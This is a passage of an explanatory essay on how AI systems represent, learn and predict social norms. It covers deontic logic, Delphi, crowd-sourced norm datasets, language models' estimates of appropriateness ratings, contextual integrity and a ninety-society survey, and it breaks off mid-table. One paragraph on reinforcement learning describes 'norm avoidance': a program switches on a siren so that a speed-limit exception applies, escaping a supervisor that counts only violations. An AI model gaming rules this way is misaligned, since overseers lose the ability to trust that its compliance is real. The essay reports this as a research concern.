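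The calculus first works out what each instruction covers. A prohibition extends to more specific acts, so the first instruction also forbids helping with the vegetables or the meat. An obligation extends to more general acts; for example, a duty to wear a helmet implies a duty to wear protective headgear. The two instructions conflict over the vegetables. The second is later and more specific, so it prevails there, while the ban on helping with the meat remains.

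The calculus also shows that some apparent conflicts between norms aren't real. If someone must cook on Monday but helping to cook that morning is optional, the two norms are compatible even though helping is a kind of cooking. The duty to cook doesn't require every kind of cooking, so the person can skip the morning and cook alone in the evening. A program therefore doesn't need a maxim to decide between the two norms.

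The conflict is harder to resolve if the woman gives her instructions in the opposite order, first asking for help with the vegetables and later saying "Do not help me cook." The ban is now the later instruction, but the request is the more specific one. The ban prevails under the rules of Olson and colleagues, which seems right in a kitchen. Lawyers often decide the other way, on the principle that a later general statute doesn't by itself repeal an earlier specific one. So a programmer who has listed the maxims still has to find out how the community ranks them.

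### What the rules leave out

A rule against taking vehicles into a public park is Hart's best-known example of a rule that is hard to state precisely. A car is clearly a vehicle, but *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on using formalised law to train legal AI, mentions toy cars, bicycles and tanks on war memorials as doubtful cases. A programmer could define a vehicle as something with wheels that carries a person, but that would ban pushchairs. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) emphasises Hart's answer, that past decisions settle later disputes about the same point. In a formal system, each decision could become a new constitutive norm, such as "a bicycle counts as a vehicle", but the program would have no such norm for doubtful cases that nobody has decided yet.

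*XAI-LAW* (2026), which presents a logic-programming tool for legal decisions, handles vagueness more openly. Whether a theft counts as robbery or as snatching can depend on how closely the stolen object was attached to the victim's body, which nobody can measure objectively. The tool considers several possible levels of attachment and works out a separate set of conclusions for each. If a photograph shows a gap between the victim's handbag and her waist, the user can add a constraint that rules out some of the levels. The court then makes the remaining choice, as it should, but a delivery robot at the park gate has to decide immediately.

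*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) lists another hard case about meaning, whether an ambulance is a "vehicle" under the park rule. An ambulance is plainly a vehicle, but nobody wants the rule to keep one away from a man having a heart attack in the park. The rule needs an exception, which a better definition won't provide. If the town council adds one for ambulances, somebody will soon ask about the gardener's truck, and about an ambulance whose crew only want to eat lunch in the park. Default rules make it easy to add each exception without rewriting the rest, but someone still has to think of it. Alcaraz notes that programmers often write exceptions by hand, which limits how far the method can scale.

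Many norms have never been put into words because writers assume that readers know them. Kayser and Nouioua, in *About Norms and Causes*, noticed that readers can still infer norms from texts, because people write about departures from them. They ask what caused the event in a text, since the answer often reveals a norm that someone broke. In an example they borrow from the philosopher J. L. Mackie, somebody lights a cigarette and an explosion follows. People would say the cause was a gas leak if this happened at home, but smoking if it happened at an oil refinery.

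In one accident report, the writer says he stopped to let a fire engine through and the car behind ran into him. The report doesn't mention any rule. The analysis adds the rule that a following driver must stop when the car in front stops. It also assumes that the second driver had control of her car and so could have stopped. The program gives her failure to stop, when she had a duty to and was able to, as the cause of the accident. If she had been unable to stop, the program would have searched for an earlier fault that explained why.

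Reports can also involve conflicts between norms. A driver who swerved to avoid a child and hit a parked car broke the norm that drivers must always keep control of their vehicles. But he was obeying a more important norm against harming people, so Kayser and Nouioua trace the accident to the child who ran into the road.

They analysed 73 reports and wrote 74 rules for the first two of their system's three layers. They did the derivations by hand and assumed that some other program could turn French sentences into logic, so the project was an untested design with worked examples. They said they were interested in norms as common practice, but the rules they needed are mostly about what drivers must do. That supports their main idea, because people explaining an accident look for a fault and not just for something unusual. The method should work less well for norms that people break routinely,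 because a driver who was doing 57 in a 50 zone has little reason to mention it, especially to her insurer.

### Learning what is normal and what is required

Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, built a system that learns from plain English sentences and stores what people usually do separately from what they are required to do. Each entry, called a norm frame, records a behaviour and its context. Separate slots record whether the behaviour is obligatory, optional or impermissible, and how common it is, from "never" to "continuously". From "You should not steal" and "People sometimes steal", the system learns that stealing is impermissible and that it sometimes happens, without either fact affecting the other.

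The system combines conflicting testimony with Dempster-Shafer theory, a way of calculating degrees of belief that can leave some belief uncommitted. In one example, a bus driver says that passengers may eat on the bus, two friends say not to, a stranger says that one should, and a sign says that one can. The system reads these as two votes for "optional", two for "impermissible" and one for "obligatory". Each vote puts 0.9 on its own answer and leaves 0.1 uncommitted. The theory multiplies these figures for every combination of sources and discards the combinations that contradict each other:

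- optional: (1 − 0.1²) × 0.1³ = 0.00099
- impermissible: (1 − 0.1²) × 0.1³ = 0.00099
- obligatory: 0.9 × 0.1⁴ = 0.00009
- uncommitted: 0.1⁵ = 0.00001

Scaling these figures to add up to 1 gives a belief of about 0.48 in "optional", 0.48 in "impermissible" and 0.04 in "obligatory". Before scaling, they add up to only 0.00208, because the calculation discarded over 99% of the total when the sources contradicted one another. The system still seems well informed, since almost no belief is left uncommitted. The calculation also gave the driver and the sign no more weight than the two friends, although the bus company presumably decides whether passengers may eat.

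Olson and Forbus tested the system on 100 sentences that stated norms, half about what people should do and half about what they do, and 135 that didn't. It found a norm in all 100 and wrongly found one in four of the 135. It then correctly answered all 94 questions about what it had learned. The questions came from the same sentences that had taught it, and the researchers wrote both the extraction rules and some of the sentences, so the perfect score shows only that the parts work together. The system was supposed to ignore "Karli yelled in the library" as a sentence without a norm. Kayser and Nouioua would have treated it as evidence of a norm, since writers rarely report that someone yelled unless it was out of place.

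### Rules combined with language models

In *Harnessing the power of LLMs for normative reasoning in MASs*, Savarimuthu, Ranathunga and Cranefield (2024) call symbolic reasoning about norms brittle and object that its users often assume the norms are known in advance. They propose building agents around language models, which have learned a great deal about norms from text. Researchers have also tried to keep the symbolic logic and use language models to write it, as in the 2025 work on translating legal texts into defeasible deontic logic. Both approaches require the model to distinguish obligations from permissions reliably.

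*Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tested five models from 2024 on 640 short inferences with "must", "may" and similar words. The best model, GPT-4o, gave the expected answer 84% of the time, and 97% when the prompt included a solved example of each pattern. Most models did poorly on the step from "obligatory" to "permitted", though they generally accepted the equivalent step from "not permitted" to "not obligatory".

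Some of these errors are open to dispute. GPT-4o rejected the inference from "You must take care of your health" to "You can choose to take care of your health" because it interpreted "can choose to" as meaning that the matter is optional. Olson and Forbus programmed their system to interpret "can" in much the same way. The models also tended to accept Ross's inference about the letter, which the benchmark counts as wrong although it is valid in standard deontic logic. More worryingly, GPT-4o scored 94% when the sentences agreed with common sense and 72% when they didn't, as with "It is not obligatory to care for your children". This matters for a program that applies a foreign community's rules, because many of those rules will conflict with what the program treats as common sense.

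Checking whether someone has broken a rule is a separate skill. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests it with a task devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. A model is given the rule that the guard must unlock the door if it is sunny, and has to choose which of four cards to check. It should choose the sunny day and the guard who leaves, since only these could reveal a breach. Three of nine models chose correctly, and five did on a similar problem about a lawyer filing a document. The paper presents both problems as examples of errors, so they don't show how often models fail. The first is also slightly unfair, because a guard can unlock a door and then leave.

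A program could apply formal rules and leave vague terms to a language model, but it would then inherit the unreliability that Choi and others found when models interpret legal wording. *Speaking of Language* (2026) reports that even the leading models still give some implausible yes-or-no answers.

### Rules for programs that learn by reward

Formal norms can also restrain reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Neufeld tried this with the video game Pac-Man, where the player earns points by eating ghosts. The rules required Pac-Man to be benevolent and defined benevolence in a way that ruled out eating ghosts. At each step, a theorem prover checked whether the rules forbade the chosen action, and the program was punished if they did. Neufeld reports that Pac-Man learned to leave the ghosts alone, whatever the size of the punishment.

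In a richer setting, a program that adds punishments to rewards may violate a norm whenever the reward outweighs the punishment. Alcaraz argues that this approach suits ethical trade-offs better than obligations. In later work on Neufeld's approach, the program estimates rewards and violations separately, then picks the most rewarding action among those that keep expected violations within a limit. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) similarly looks for the best way to carry out a task among those that satisfy the norms.

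Alcaraz's own design adds advisers, which are programs that argue for and against applying a norm on behalf of people with different interests, such as the user, the manufacturer and the police. For instance, a taxi's advisers might argue that the speed limit doesn't apply because the passenger is hurt, and then that it does because the injury is only a scratch. The design accepts an argument if nothing attacks it, or if other accepted arguments defeat everything that does. Another part of the design is meant to learn such exceptions from records of behaviour, so that nobody has to list them all.

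Exceptions also give a learning program a new way to misbehave, which Alcaraz calls norm avoidance. If the speed limit doesn't apply to a car with its siren on, a program trained to arrive early may learn to switch on the siren. It then commits no violation under the rules as written, so a supervisor that counts only violations won't penalize it.

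## Predicting norms from text and people's ratings

Programmers can collect people's judgements of many cases and train a program to predict how people would judge a new one, instead of writing out norms and their exceptions. The program might predict that people would rate singing at a job interview as 1 on a scale from 0 to 9, without containing a rule against it. This approach treats the norm as a number to estimate, and the program does well when its estimates are close to people's ratings.

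### Rules of thumb from crowd workers

Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020), in *Social Chemistry 101*, collected 292,000 short judgements of everyday conduct. They started from 104,000 one-sentence situations. About 62,000 were titles of posts on two Reddit forums, where people confess something or ask whether they have behaved badly, and the rest came from an advice column and a collection of short stories. Paid online crowd workers wrote one to five "rules of thumb" for each situation, as if teaching a five-year-old the basics of acceptable conduct. Each rule had to name an action and judge it, as in "It is rude to run a blender at 5am."

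The rules for one situation can conflict. For "punching a friend who stole from me", they include that injuring a person is unacceptable, that people should not steal, and that it is OK to want revenge. Workers also labelled the rules and actions on 12 dimensions, such as whether the action is legal, how much pressure people feel to do or avoid it, and how many people would probably agree.

The agreement label is one worker's guess about what other people think, and the Princeton students and Riyadh husbands show how wrong such guesses can be. Forbes and colleagues call the rules descriptive because they asked people for judgements instead of deriving them from a theory. But a worker who writes that injuring people is unacceptable is stating a norm, not describing anyone's opinion. The researchers can make a descriptive claim about her, that she wrote this when they asked.

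### Delphi

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) introduced Delphi, a program trained on most of these judgements. A user typed in a description of an act, and Delphi returned a short verdict such as "It's rude". Its training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, held 1.7 million examples, about 1.5 million of them from Social Chemistry 101. Software made many of these by rewording. For instance, it changed "It is kind to protect the feelings of others" to "It is rude to protect the feelings of others" and paired the new sentence with an answer that rejects it. The data therefore contains considerably fewer than 1.7 million separate human judgements.

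Delphi's verdicts often changed sensibly with the details. For example, it judged killing a bear to be wrong, killing one to save a child to be okay, and killing one to please a child to be wrong. The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), reports that Delphi's answers agreed with crowd workers' judgements on 92.8% of new examples from the Norm Bank, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4. However, GPT-4 had been shown no examples of the task, and including some in the prompt raised the older GPT-3's score from 60.2% to 82.8%. Part of Delphi's lead therefore probably came from having learned how the Norm Bank's workers phrase things and what they consider acceptable.

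Delphi did less well with the public after the Allen Institute for AI put it online in October 2021. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* describes what followed. Delphi's answers implied that parents could spend $15 million on their children's Christmas presents, but that spending $15 billion was wasteful. Users also easily got racist and pro-genocidal verdicts from it. Within days the website carried a disclaimer, and soon afterwards users had to accept terms before asking anything.

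### Is a predicted opinion a moral verdict?

Critics replied the next month with *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021). Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, developed the objection that Delphi presented average opinion as if it were moral correctness. They began with what the training can achieve. Given situations *s* and the judgements *j* that people made of them, a program of this kind typically learns by making the following sum as small as possible:

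$$-\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(j_n \mid s_n)$$

The sum is lowest when the program's probabilities match how often people give each answer. If 55 in 100 people would call an act okay and 45 would call it wrong, the ideal program assigns these answers probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. At best, then, it reproduces what one population would have answered when the researchers collected the data. A program that prints only its most probable answer loses even some of that. It prints "It's okay", and the 45 dissenters disappear. (Strictly, this reports the most common opinion and not the average one, but the objection applies to both.)

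Talat and colleagues compared averaging people's moral judgments with a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the mean of their guesses was nearly right. Averaging worked there because the ox had a weight that someone could check. They thought treating morality the same way was a category error, and gave the example of hostility towards Roma people, a majority view in some parts of Europe. A program trained on ratings from those places could learn to rate that hostility as correct. They called the approach "populism without democracy" and argued that a society's ethics changes through argument and dissent, while a verdict drawn from past opinion allows for neither.

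They also argued that a program that outputs moral judgements is normative whatever its makers call it. Von Wright's distinction between norms and norm statements helps show how far they are right. "Most of the American workers we asked would call this wrong" is a norm statement, whereas "It's wrong" is a verdict that names no community. Delphi's answers took the second form, although its data supported only the first. Better wording would fix that, so the argument goes too far when applied to programs that name the people whose opinions they predict. It is much stronger against a system that acts on its predictions, because then nobody reads the wording.

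In their 2025 paper, Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a predictor of American participants' judgements. They do not endorse the judgements in the Norm Bank, and they acknowledge that Delphi "certainly is not ready" to guide people's everyday ethical decisions. Their framework comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that philosophers look for patterns in people's judgements of particular cases. Rawls later added that principles of justice should also correct those judgements. But even in 1951 he wanted the considered judgements of competent people, whereas the Norm Bank recorded those of whichever crowd workers took the job.

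Jiang and colleagues tried two ways of correcting Delphi. In one, they trained a new version on workers' judgments of about 78,000 questions that users had put to the public version, many of them about race or gender. To test it, they combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, in sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi had rejected 1.3% of these sentences, and the new version rejected 0.7%. With "should have the right" instead, the figures were 0.2% and 0.1%. The researchers count every rejection as bias. But some of the groups were people from particular countries, such as North Korea, and a sentence about the rights they *have* could be a statement about their country's law, in which case rejecting it might be accurate.

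The other correction adds ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, including "do not kill", and selects the verdict that best fits both the rules and Delphi's own answers. This raised accuracy on deliberately provocative questions by 3.7% and lowered it on the Norm Bank by 2.0%. Some loss is to be expected if the rules sometimes overrule popular opinion. Accuracy on the Norm Bank can't show whether those changes were improvements, because it is scored against the workers' opinions.

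Jiang and colleagues had argued that learning from many people's judgements lets researchers rely less on their own. But someone still had to choose Gert's rules over others. Making that choice seems reasonable if it blocks approval of genocide, but it means that the researchers owe users a justification for the rules. The graph behind each verdict shows users which rules and answers produced it. Talat and colleagues most wanted users to be able to dispute the rules themselves, and the graph gives them no way to do that.

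### Asking about facts and asking about violations

Delphi's workers judged whether actions were acceptable, but developers who want to enforce a particular rule may instead collect labels for facts and apply the rule afterwards, much as a symbolic reasoner does. To enforce a dress code, for example, they could train a program to recognise short skirts and count each one as a violation.

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether this gives the same results as asking people directly. They invented codes for office or school clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments in an online forum. Each code banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code they gathered 2,000 photographs or comments, and 20 people labelled each item in each of two conditions:

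- **Descriptive:** people saw no rule and said whether each of the three features was present. The researchers counted any "yes" as a violation.
- **Normative:** people read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then picked the features that justified their answer.

The descriptive method produced more violations under all four codes, although the two methods should logically agree. The share of people whose answers implied a violation was higher by 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and by less than 8 for clothing and comments. The two methods' results differed significantly on only 3.5% of the comments but on 37.8% of the meals, and on 63% of the meals whose features people disagreed about.

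The method of counting could explain some of this. If people wrongly tick a feature 10% of the time, three questions will produce at least one wrong "yes" for 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, of harmless items. A person who answers a single question about the rule can make only one error. But people also reported 11 of the 12 features less often in the normative condition, though that comparison isn't quite fair either, because someone who has just found no violation has little reason to tick any features. More convincingly, on a sample of the items, it made no significant difference whether people gave the verdict before or after assessing the features, so they seem to have been more lenient simply because they knew a rule was at stake.

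Balagopalan and colleagues told a third group what the features were for, such as judging whether clothes suit an office, but didn't give them the rule. This group's labels still differed from the normative ones, so lack of context doesn't explain the gap.

The harshness carried over to programs trained on the factual labels, which wrongly reported violations more often under every code than programs trained on people's verdicts. The loss of accuracy was as large as if the researchers had corrupted 20 to 40% of the training labels or thrown away 50 to 95% of the data. For forum comments, switching to verdict labels improved a small model's accuracy by 5.5%, while keeping the factual labels and using a larger model improved accuracy by only 2.1%.

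Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give others the benefit of the doubt because a wrong verdict can hurt someone, whereas a wrong description is only a mistake. That would be a good reason for leniency when a dog's owner may lose her home, but a poor one when the rule protects somebody, as a rule about allergens in school meals would. A program trained on verdicts copies how lenient its labellers were, so its developers still have to decide whether that degree of leniency suits the rule.

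Later studies have put both kinds of question to language models. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) asked models directly whether someone had broken a rule. Their answers, like people's, depended on both the rule's wording and its purpose, which matters in cases like the ambulance in the park. Changing the instructions or the answer scale shifted the answers but did not remove this pattern. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) gave six models paired descriptive and normative questions about 697 scenarios. The overall classification of one model, Mistral Large 3, changed depending on whether the prompt made it pick a single answer, so a model's apparent ability to keep the two questions apart can depend on how it is tested.

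### Predicting how appropriate people find things

The most impressive results come from general-purpose language models not trained on a special collection of norms. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.5 on 555 scenarios, which combined 37 behaviours, such as laughing, flirting and reading, with 15 situations, such as a bus, a church and a job interview. In January 2023, 555 Americans had each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked GPT-4.5 five times to estimate Americans' average rating of each scenario, and averaged its answers.

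GPT-4.5's estimates explained 89% of the variance in the human averages. They were off by 0.68 points on a typical scenario, and all 555 participants were off by more. Because people could answer only in whole numbers, the researchers also rounded the model's estimates, which still came closer to the average than 553 of the participants did. Three models released later in 2025 did nearly as well. With rounding, Gemini 2.5 Pro came closer than 98.7% of participants, GPT-5 closer than 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 closer than 96.0%.

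GPT-5 explained slightly more of the variance than GPT-4.5 (91%) but had a larger typical error, 0.81. This is possible because a model can put scenarios in nearly the right order while consistently rating them too high or too low. A robot can use the order alone to choose between two ways of getting someone's attention, but it also needs accurate ratings if its actions must stay above some minimum rating.

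The table shows some of GPT-4.5's largest errors beside the other models' errors on the same scenarios. A minus sign means the model rated the behaviour as less appropriate than people did.

| Scenario | People's average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wave to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | −4.70 | +1.13 | +0.13 | +0.70 |
| Read in church | 6.43 | −3.70 | +1.62 | −4.08 | −1.51 |
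| Run at a football game | 4.55 | +3.22 | +1.14 | +3.30 | +1.97 |
| Kiss at the movies | 4.57 | +2.84 | +2.96 | +2.18 | +1.54 |
| Mumble at the movies | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 |
| Read in class | 7.89 | −2.60 | −0.19 | −5.74 | −4.86 |

Strimling and colleagues think people took "read in church" to mean reading hymns or scripture, while the models treated it as something like bringing a novel. They also suggest that mumbling is the politest way to talk during a film, and that films and books make kissing in cinemas look more acceptable than it is. These explanations are plausible guesses. The disagreement over the reading examples may have less to do with norms than with how briefly the scenarios describe what the person is doing.

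Across all 555 scenarios, the correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60. Some correlation is inevitable, because the researchers compared every model with the same human averages, and any sampling error in an average affects all the models alike. But the averages typically had a standard error of about 0.3, which is too small to account for most of the correlation. So a developer can't simply check one model's estimate against another's.

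### Who had the harder task?

The claim that GPT-4.5 beat every participant compares two different tasks, because the model estimated the group's average while the people gave their own ratings. Suppose half of a group rates flirting on a bus at 3 and the other half at 7, so the average is 5. A woman who answers 3 is off by 2 points, even if she knows exactly how opinion divides. A model that answers 5 makes no error, though nobody in the group holds that view. Some of the participants' "error" was therefore just disagreement. As the blog post *LLM knowledge of social norms* (2025) explains, good performance here means closeness to the average human judgement, so a thoughtful dissenter scores badly even if she is right.

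Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate appropriateness are reporting what they take the shared standard to be, not their personal preference. This is partly persuasive, since a person who likes to sing on buses can still rate it as inappropriate. The reply cites research on pluralistic ignorance, but that research also supports the objection, because the Princeton students answered differently for themselves and for the average student. People can and do separate their own view from the one they attribute to others. Strimling and colleagues accept this as a limitation and propose giving people and models the same task.

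A 2026 preprint, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, uses the same 555 scenarios to compare six models with 320 people who also had to estimate the average. The models clearly outperformed the average person, a more modest result than beating nearly everyone, but from a much fairer comparison. Many people gave extreme ratings even when asked to estimate an average. Combining several models' estimates helped little because their errors were so similar, and the best results came from combining models' estimates with people's.

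This is strong evidence that a model can learn Americans' injunctive norms for ordinary behaviour largely from text. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) extends the question to 90 societies. Text also pulls models towards what people think is ideal, as Sivaprasad and colleagues argued, but asking a model for a specified group's average rating probably limits this effect.

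### Norms in pictures

A robot usually has to work from camera images, without a written description of the scene. Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026), in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, tested five models that accept both text and images on five norms: knocking before entering, not littering, keeping one's place in a line, being punctual and offering a seat to an elderly person. Each norm had six stories. In some, the main character followed the norm, with or without praise. In others, she broke it and was met with silence, gentle advice or a scolding. In the sixth, someone also punished the bystanders who had failed to object.

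GPT-4o wrote the 30 stories and drew each as a four-panel comic strip. The models then answered eight questions about each version, such as what the norm was and whether anyone scolded the violator. Two of the researchers set the correct answers, and outside evaluators who checked some of the stories almost always agreed with those answers.

The models averaged 95% on the text and 84% on the comics. GPT-4o did best, at 98.75% and 92.5%. It might have had an advantage with its own drawings, but it also led on a small set that another program drew. The lower scores on images may come from failing to follow the panels or from unclear drawings, rather than from weaker reasoning about norms. The researchers suspect that some drawings did not show the seat-offering clearly. Most of the questions also test comprehension, since a reader can tell that a character is scolded without knowing whether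 she deserved it. The models tested are older, and newer ones may well do better.

Performance was worst on the stories where someone punished the silent bystanders, with a median accuracy of 75%. Rules about who should enforce a norm, and how, are called metanorms. They matter in practice because someone who knows that littering is wrong may still not know whether to say so to a stranger. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, including Bicchieri, 2026) argues that work on AI has focused too much on what is acceptable and too little on how people respond to violations.

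### Deciding whether to follow the prediction

Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that developers could use such models to build robots that identify and punish norm violations. But recognising that a man has dropped a cup does not give a robot the standing to punish him. Passers-by might well resent a frown from a machine, even if they would accept one from a neighbour.

In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants rated how appropriate it was for one player to keep or share a sum of money, when either a person or a language model acting for a person made the choice. The division they thought most appropriate was the same in both cases. But they rated the same choices as less appropriate overall when the model made them, and the difference was larger for stingy divisions than for generous ones. A developer who uses ratings of human conduct to decide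 what a machine may do could therefore overestimate what people will tolerate from it.

An average also leaves out how much people disagree, which may matter to a decision. Kissing at the movies got 4.57, which could mean that nearly everyone was lukewarm or that half the audience approved and half objected. A couple who kiss can expect to be left alone in the first case, but in the second they can expect someone to complain. Predicting the whole spread of ratings would help, but the couple would still have to decide how many complaints they are willing to accept.

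Giving the program a fuller description of the situation closes other gaps. People would give ringing a neighbour's doorbell at 3 a.m. a low rating, but a high one if the reason was that the house is on fire. Delphi handled many exceptions like this. So a decision to break the usual norm can often be one the community would approve of, and a good enough predictor would find it.

The hard cases are those in which the community would still condemn the act after hearing everything about it. Suppose a landlord uses a program to answer enquiries in a town where most residents object to renting to Roma families, and the program predicts their objections accurately. If its developers built it to avoid disapproval, it will turn the families away, and better predictions will make it do so more reliably. If they built it to treat applicants equally, the same predictions are useful because the landlord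 can warn a family about the neighbours and prepare to support the family.

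## Norms that differ between situations and societies

To predict how people will judge an act, a program needs information about where the act happens, who does it and who else is there. Laughing is fine at a party but out of place at a funeral. The program may also need to account for the country, though for most everyday behaviour the situation matters more. Language models have learned much more about situations than about how countries differ.

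### The same act in another place

*NORMBANK* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) is a collection of about 155,000 norms and the conditions under which they apply. Researchers building earlier collections mostly started with a situation and asked what people should do in it. Ziems and colleagues started with a behaviour in a setting, such as drinking coffee in a café, and asked crowd workers when it would be expected, okay or unexpected. For example, drinking coffee there is normal for a customer but not for a barista on duty.

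The workers could specify a person's role, attributes such as age or religion, what else the person was doing, and features of the environment such as the time of day or the country. They joined these conditions with "and" and "or". In one entry, spitting at a dentist's office is unexpected if the person is the dentist, or is a patient *and* is checking in, so the entry doesn't cover a patient in the chair.

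A program can't always work out the norm for a combination of conditions from the norms for each condition. It is usually okay to drink soda while working, and okay for a waiter to drink soda, but not okay for a waiter to drink soda while working. There are also far too many combinations to list. A setting has 5.5 roles on average, and the scheme offers 404 conditions of the environment and 578 personal attributes. Choosing one of each gives about 1.3 million combinations for a single setting, not counting the actions people might take. A program has to learn which combinations matter. Most don't; for example, a blonde barista is subject to the same rules as any other barista.

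Ziems and colleagues trained several small language models to predict the labels for pairs of settings and behaviours they had not seen. The best model was right 75% of the time. The labels are uncertain, because when other people checked a sample of the entries, a majority considered only 55% fully correct. Some of the disagreement arose because people knew different things. One worker wrote that honouring one's ancestors is normal for Cambodians at the Cambodian New Year, and another, who apparently didn't know the tradition, marked it as unexpected. All the workers lived in the United States, so a majority vote among them could easily reject a true statement about Cambodians.

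The labels also mix what is usual with what a community requires. "Expected" can mean either required or very likely, and "unexpected" can mean either forbidden or very unlikely. On the road with a limit of 50 and an average speed of 57, driving at 57 is likely but forbidden, so it would fit both labels. A driver using a program trained on these labels could not tell which meaning applied.

### Information in the wrong setting

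If a patient tells her doctor about an infection, nobody thinks she has lost her privacy, but if the doctor tells the patient's employer, most people would say she has. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) proposes a theory that explains the difference by the norms of the setting. On this theory, privacy means that personal information flows only in ways those norms allow, not that it stays secret.

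The later paper *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes each flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it is about, its type, and a "transmission principle", the condition on which the information passes. The table applies this description to the patient.

| | Patient tells doctor | Doctor tells health officials | Doctor tells employer |
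| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sender | Patient | Doctor | Doctor |
| Recipient | Doctor | Public health officials | Patient's employer |
| Person it is about | Patient | Patient | Patient |
| Type of information | An infection | An infection | An infection |
| Transmission principle | In confidence | As the law requires | Without her consent |
| Fits the norms of medicine | Yes | Yes, if the infection is dangerous to others | No |

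The theory can identify differences that the labels "public" and "private" don't capture. Nissenbaum points out that people on a street can usually see which passers-by are looking at them, whereas people on camera can't see who is watching. She is replying to defenders of street cameras, who often say that anyone walking past could see the same things. A camera changes the transmission principle even if the street and the people in it stay the same.

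A theory that judges practices by existing norms seems to favour whatever people already do. It could lead people to condemn a useful new practice just because it is new, and to approve an old one that is unjust. Suppose doctors in some country have always told husbands the results of their wives' medical tests. This practice fits the country's norms, so comparing it with them would reveal nothing wrong.

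Nissenbaum accepts that her theory is conservative, but only because it gives existing norms the benefit of the doubt. An evaluator must still consider the interests of the people affected, general ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. Confidentiality serves the purposes of medicine because patients who fear that their doctor will talk may lie or stay away. The same purposes can justify telling health officials about an infection against the patient's wishes. Nissenbaum starts from existing norms because she thinks they usually reflect a compromise among many interests. She concedes that critics may find this naive, since a practice may survive because it suits powerful people. She hopes careful evaluation will expose "the tyranny of convention" where it exists.

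This reply shows that the theory can be used to criticise the husbands' privilege. Wives have an obvious interest in deciding who knows their results, and some will avoid doctors who share them. But the criticism depends on judgements about interests and purposes, which no record of existing practice contains. People disagree about those judgements too. Nissenbaum notes, for example, that they argue about whether medicine should put prevention before cure. Giving old norms the benefit of the doubt also means that the people they harm have to make the case against them.

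Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), argues that courts would find contextual integrity hard to apply fairly. A new technology may have no norms of its own, so a judge has to compare it with something older. Scholars have compared search engines to public libraries, which keep readers' records confidential. A company that shared people's searches could still argue that sharing them served the purposes of research. Diamantis expects such uncertainties to favour companies, because they have more money and go to court more often than the individuals who sue them. This is a prediction, since American privacy law still relies mainly on giving people notice and a choice. Diamantis does not claim that a rival theory would do better.

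### A survey of ninety societies

*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) describes the Global Study of Everyday Norms, which measured how judgements vary with both situation and society. The study combined 15 behaviours, such as arguing, eating and flirting, with 10 situations, such as a job interview, a bus and a funeral. Between July 2023 and May 2024, 25,422 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate some of the resulting 150 scenarios were. The researchers coded the ratings from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate). They asked separately how common each behaviour was, so the data distinguish what people usually do from what they approve of.

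Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (2025) reports that norms differed most between situations. People around the world thought it inappropriate to listen to music on headphones at a funeral but appropriate while walking down the street.

To explain the differences between societies, the researchers asked people what was right when two values conflicted, such as when someone must either hurt another person or be disloyal to their family. Societies that put individuals' welfare and freedom ahead of loyalty, authority and purity were generally more permissive, especially about behaviour considered vulgar, but they were stricter about behaviour that causes trouble for others in a particular situation. A robot's designers therefore could not adapt it to a country by making it stricter or more permissive about all behaviour.

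The survey's participants were volunteers, and in the average society 70% were students, which limits what the survey can show about any one society. But the differences between societies in participants' values, such as belief in God, were similar to those found in nationally representative surveys (correlations of 0.73 to 0.85). The samples are therefore better evidence of how societies differ than of what most people in each one think. It is less certain that values explain the differences in norms than that the differences exist, because a correlation across societies can't show that the values produced the norms.

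### How well models know the differences

Strimling and colleagues found that models estimate Americans' everyday norms very accurately. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Kimmo Eriksson, Irina Vartanova and Pontus Strimling tested whether models can also estimate how norms differ between societies. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each scenario's average rating in each society, and compared the estimates with the survey results.

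They measured the size and the pattern of the differences separately. For size, they divided the standard deviation (the spread) of a model's estimates across societies by that of the survey's averages. A result of 1 means the differences are the right size. For pattern, they calculated the correlation between the estimates and the survey, which is high if the model gives relatively high ratings to the societies that approve more. Here is an invented example with three societies and three models.

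| | Society A | Society B | Society C | Size | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Survey | −1 | 0 | 1 | | |
| First model | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
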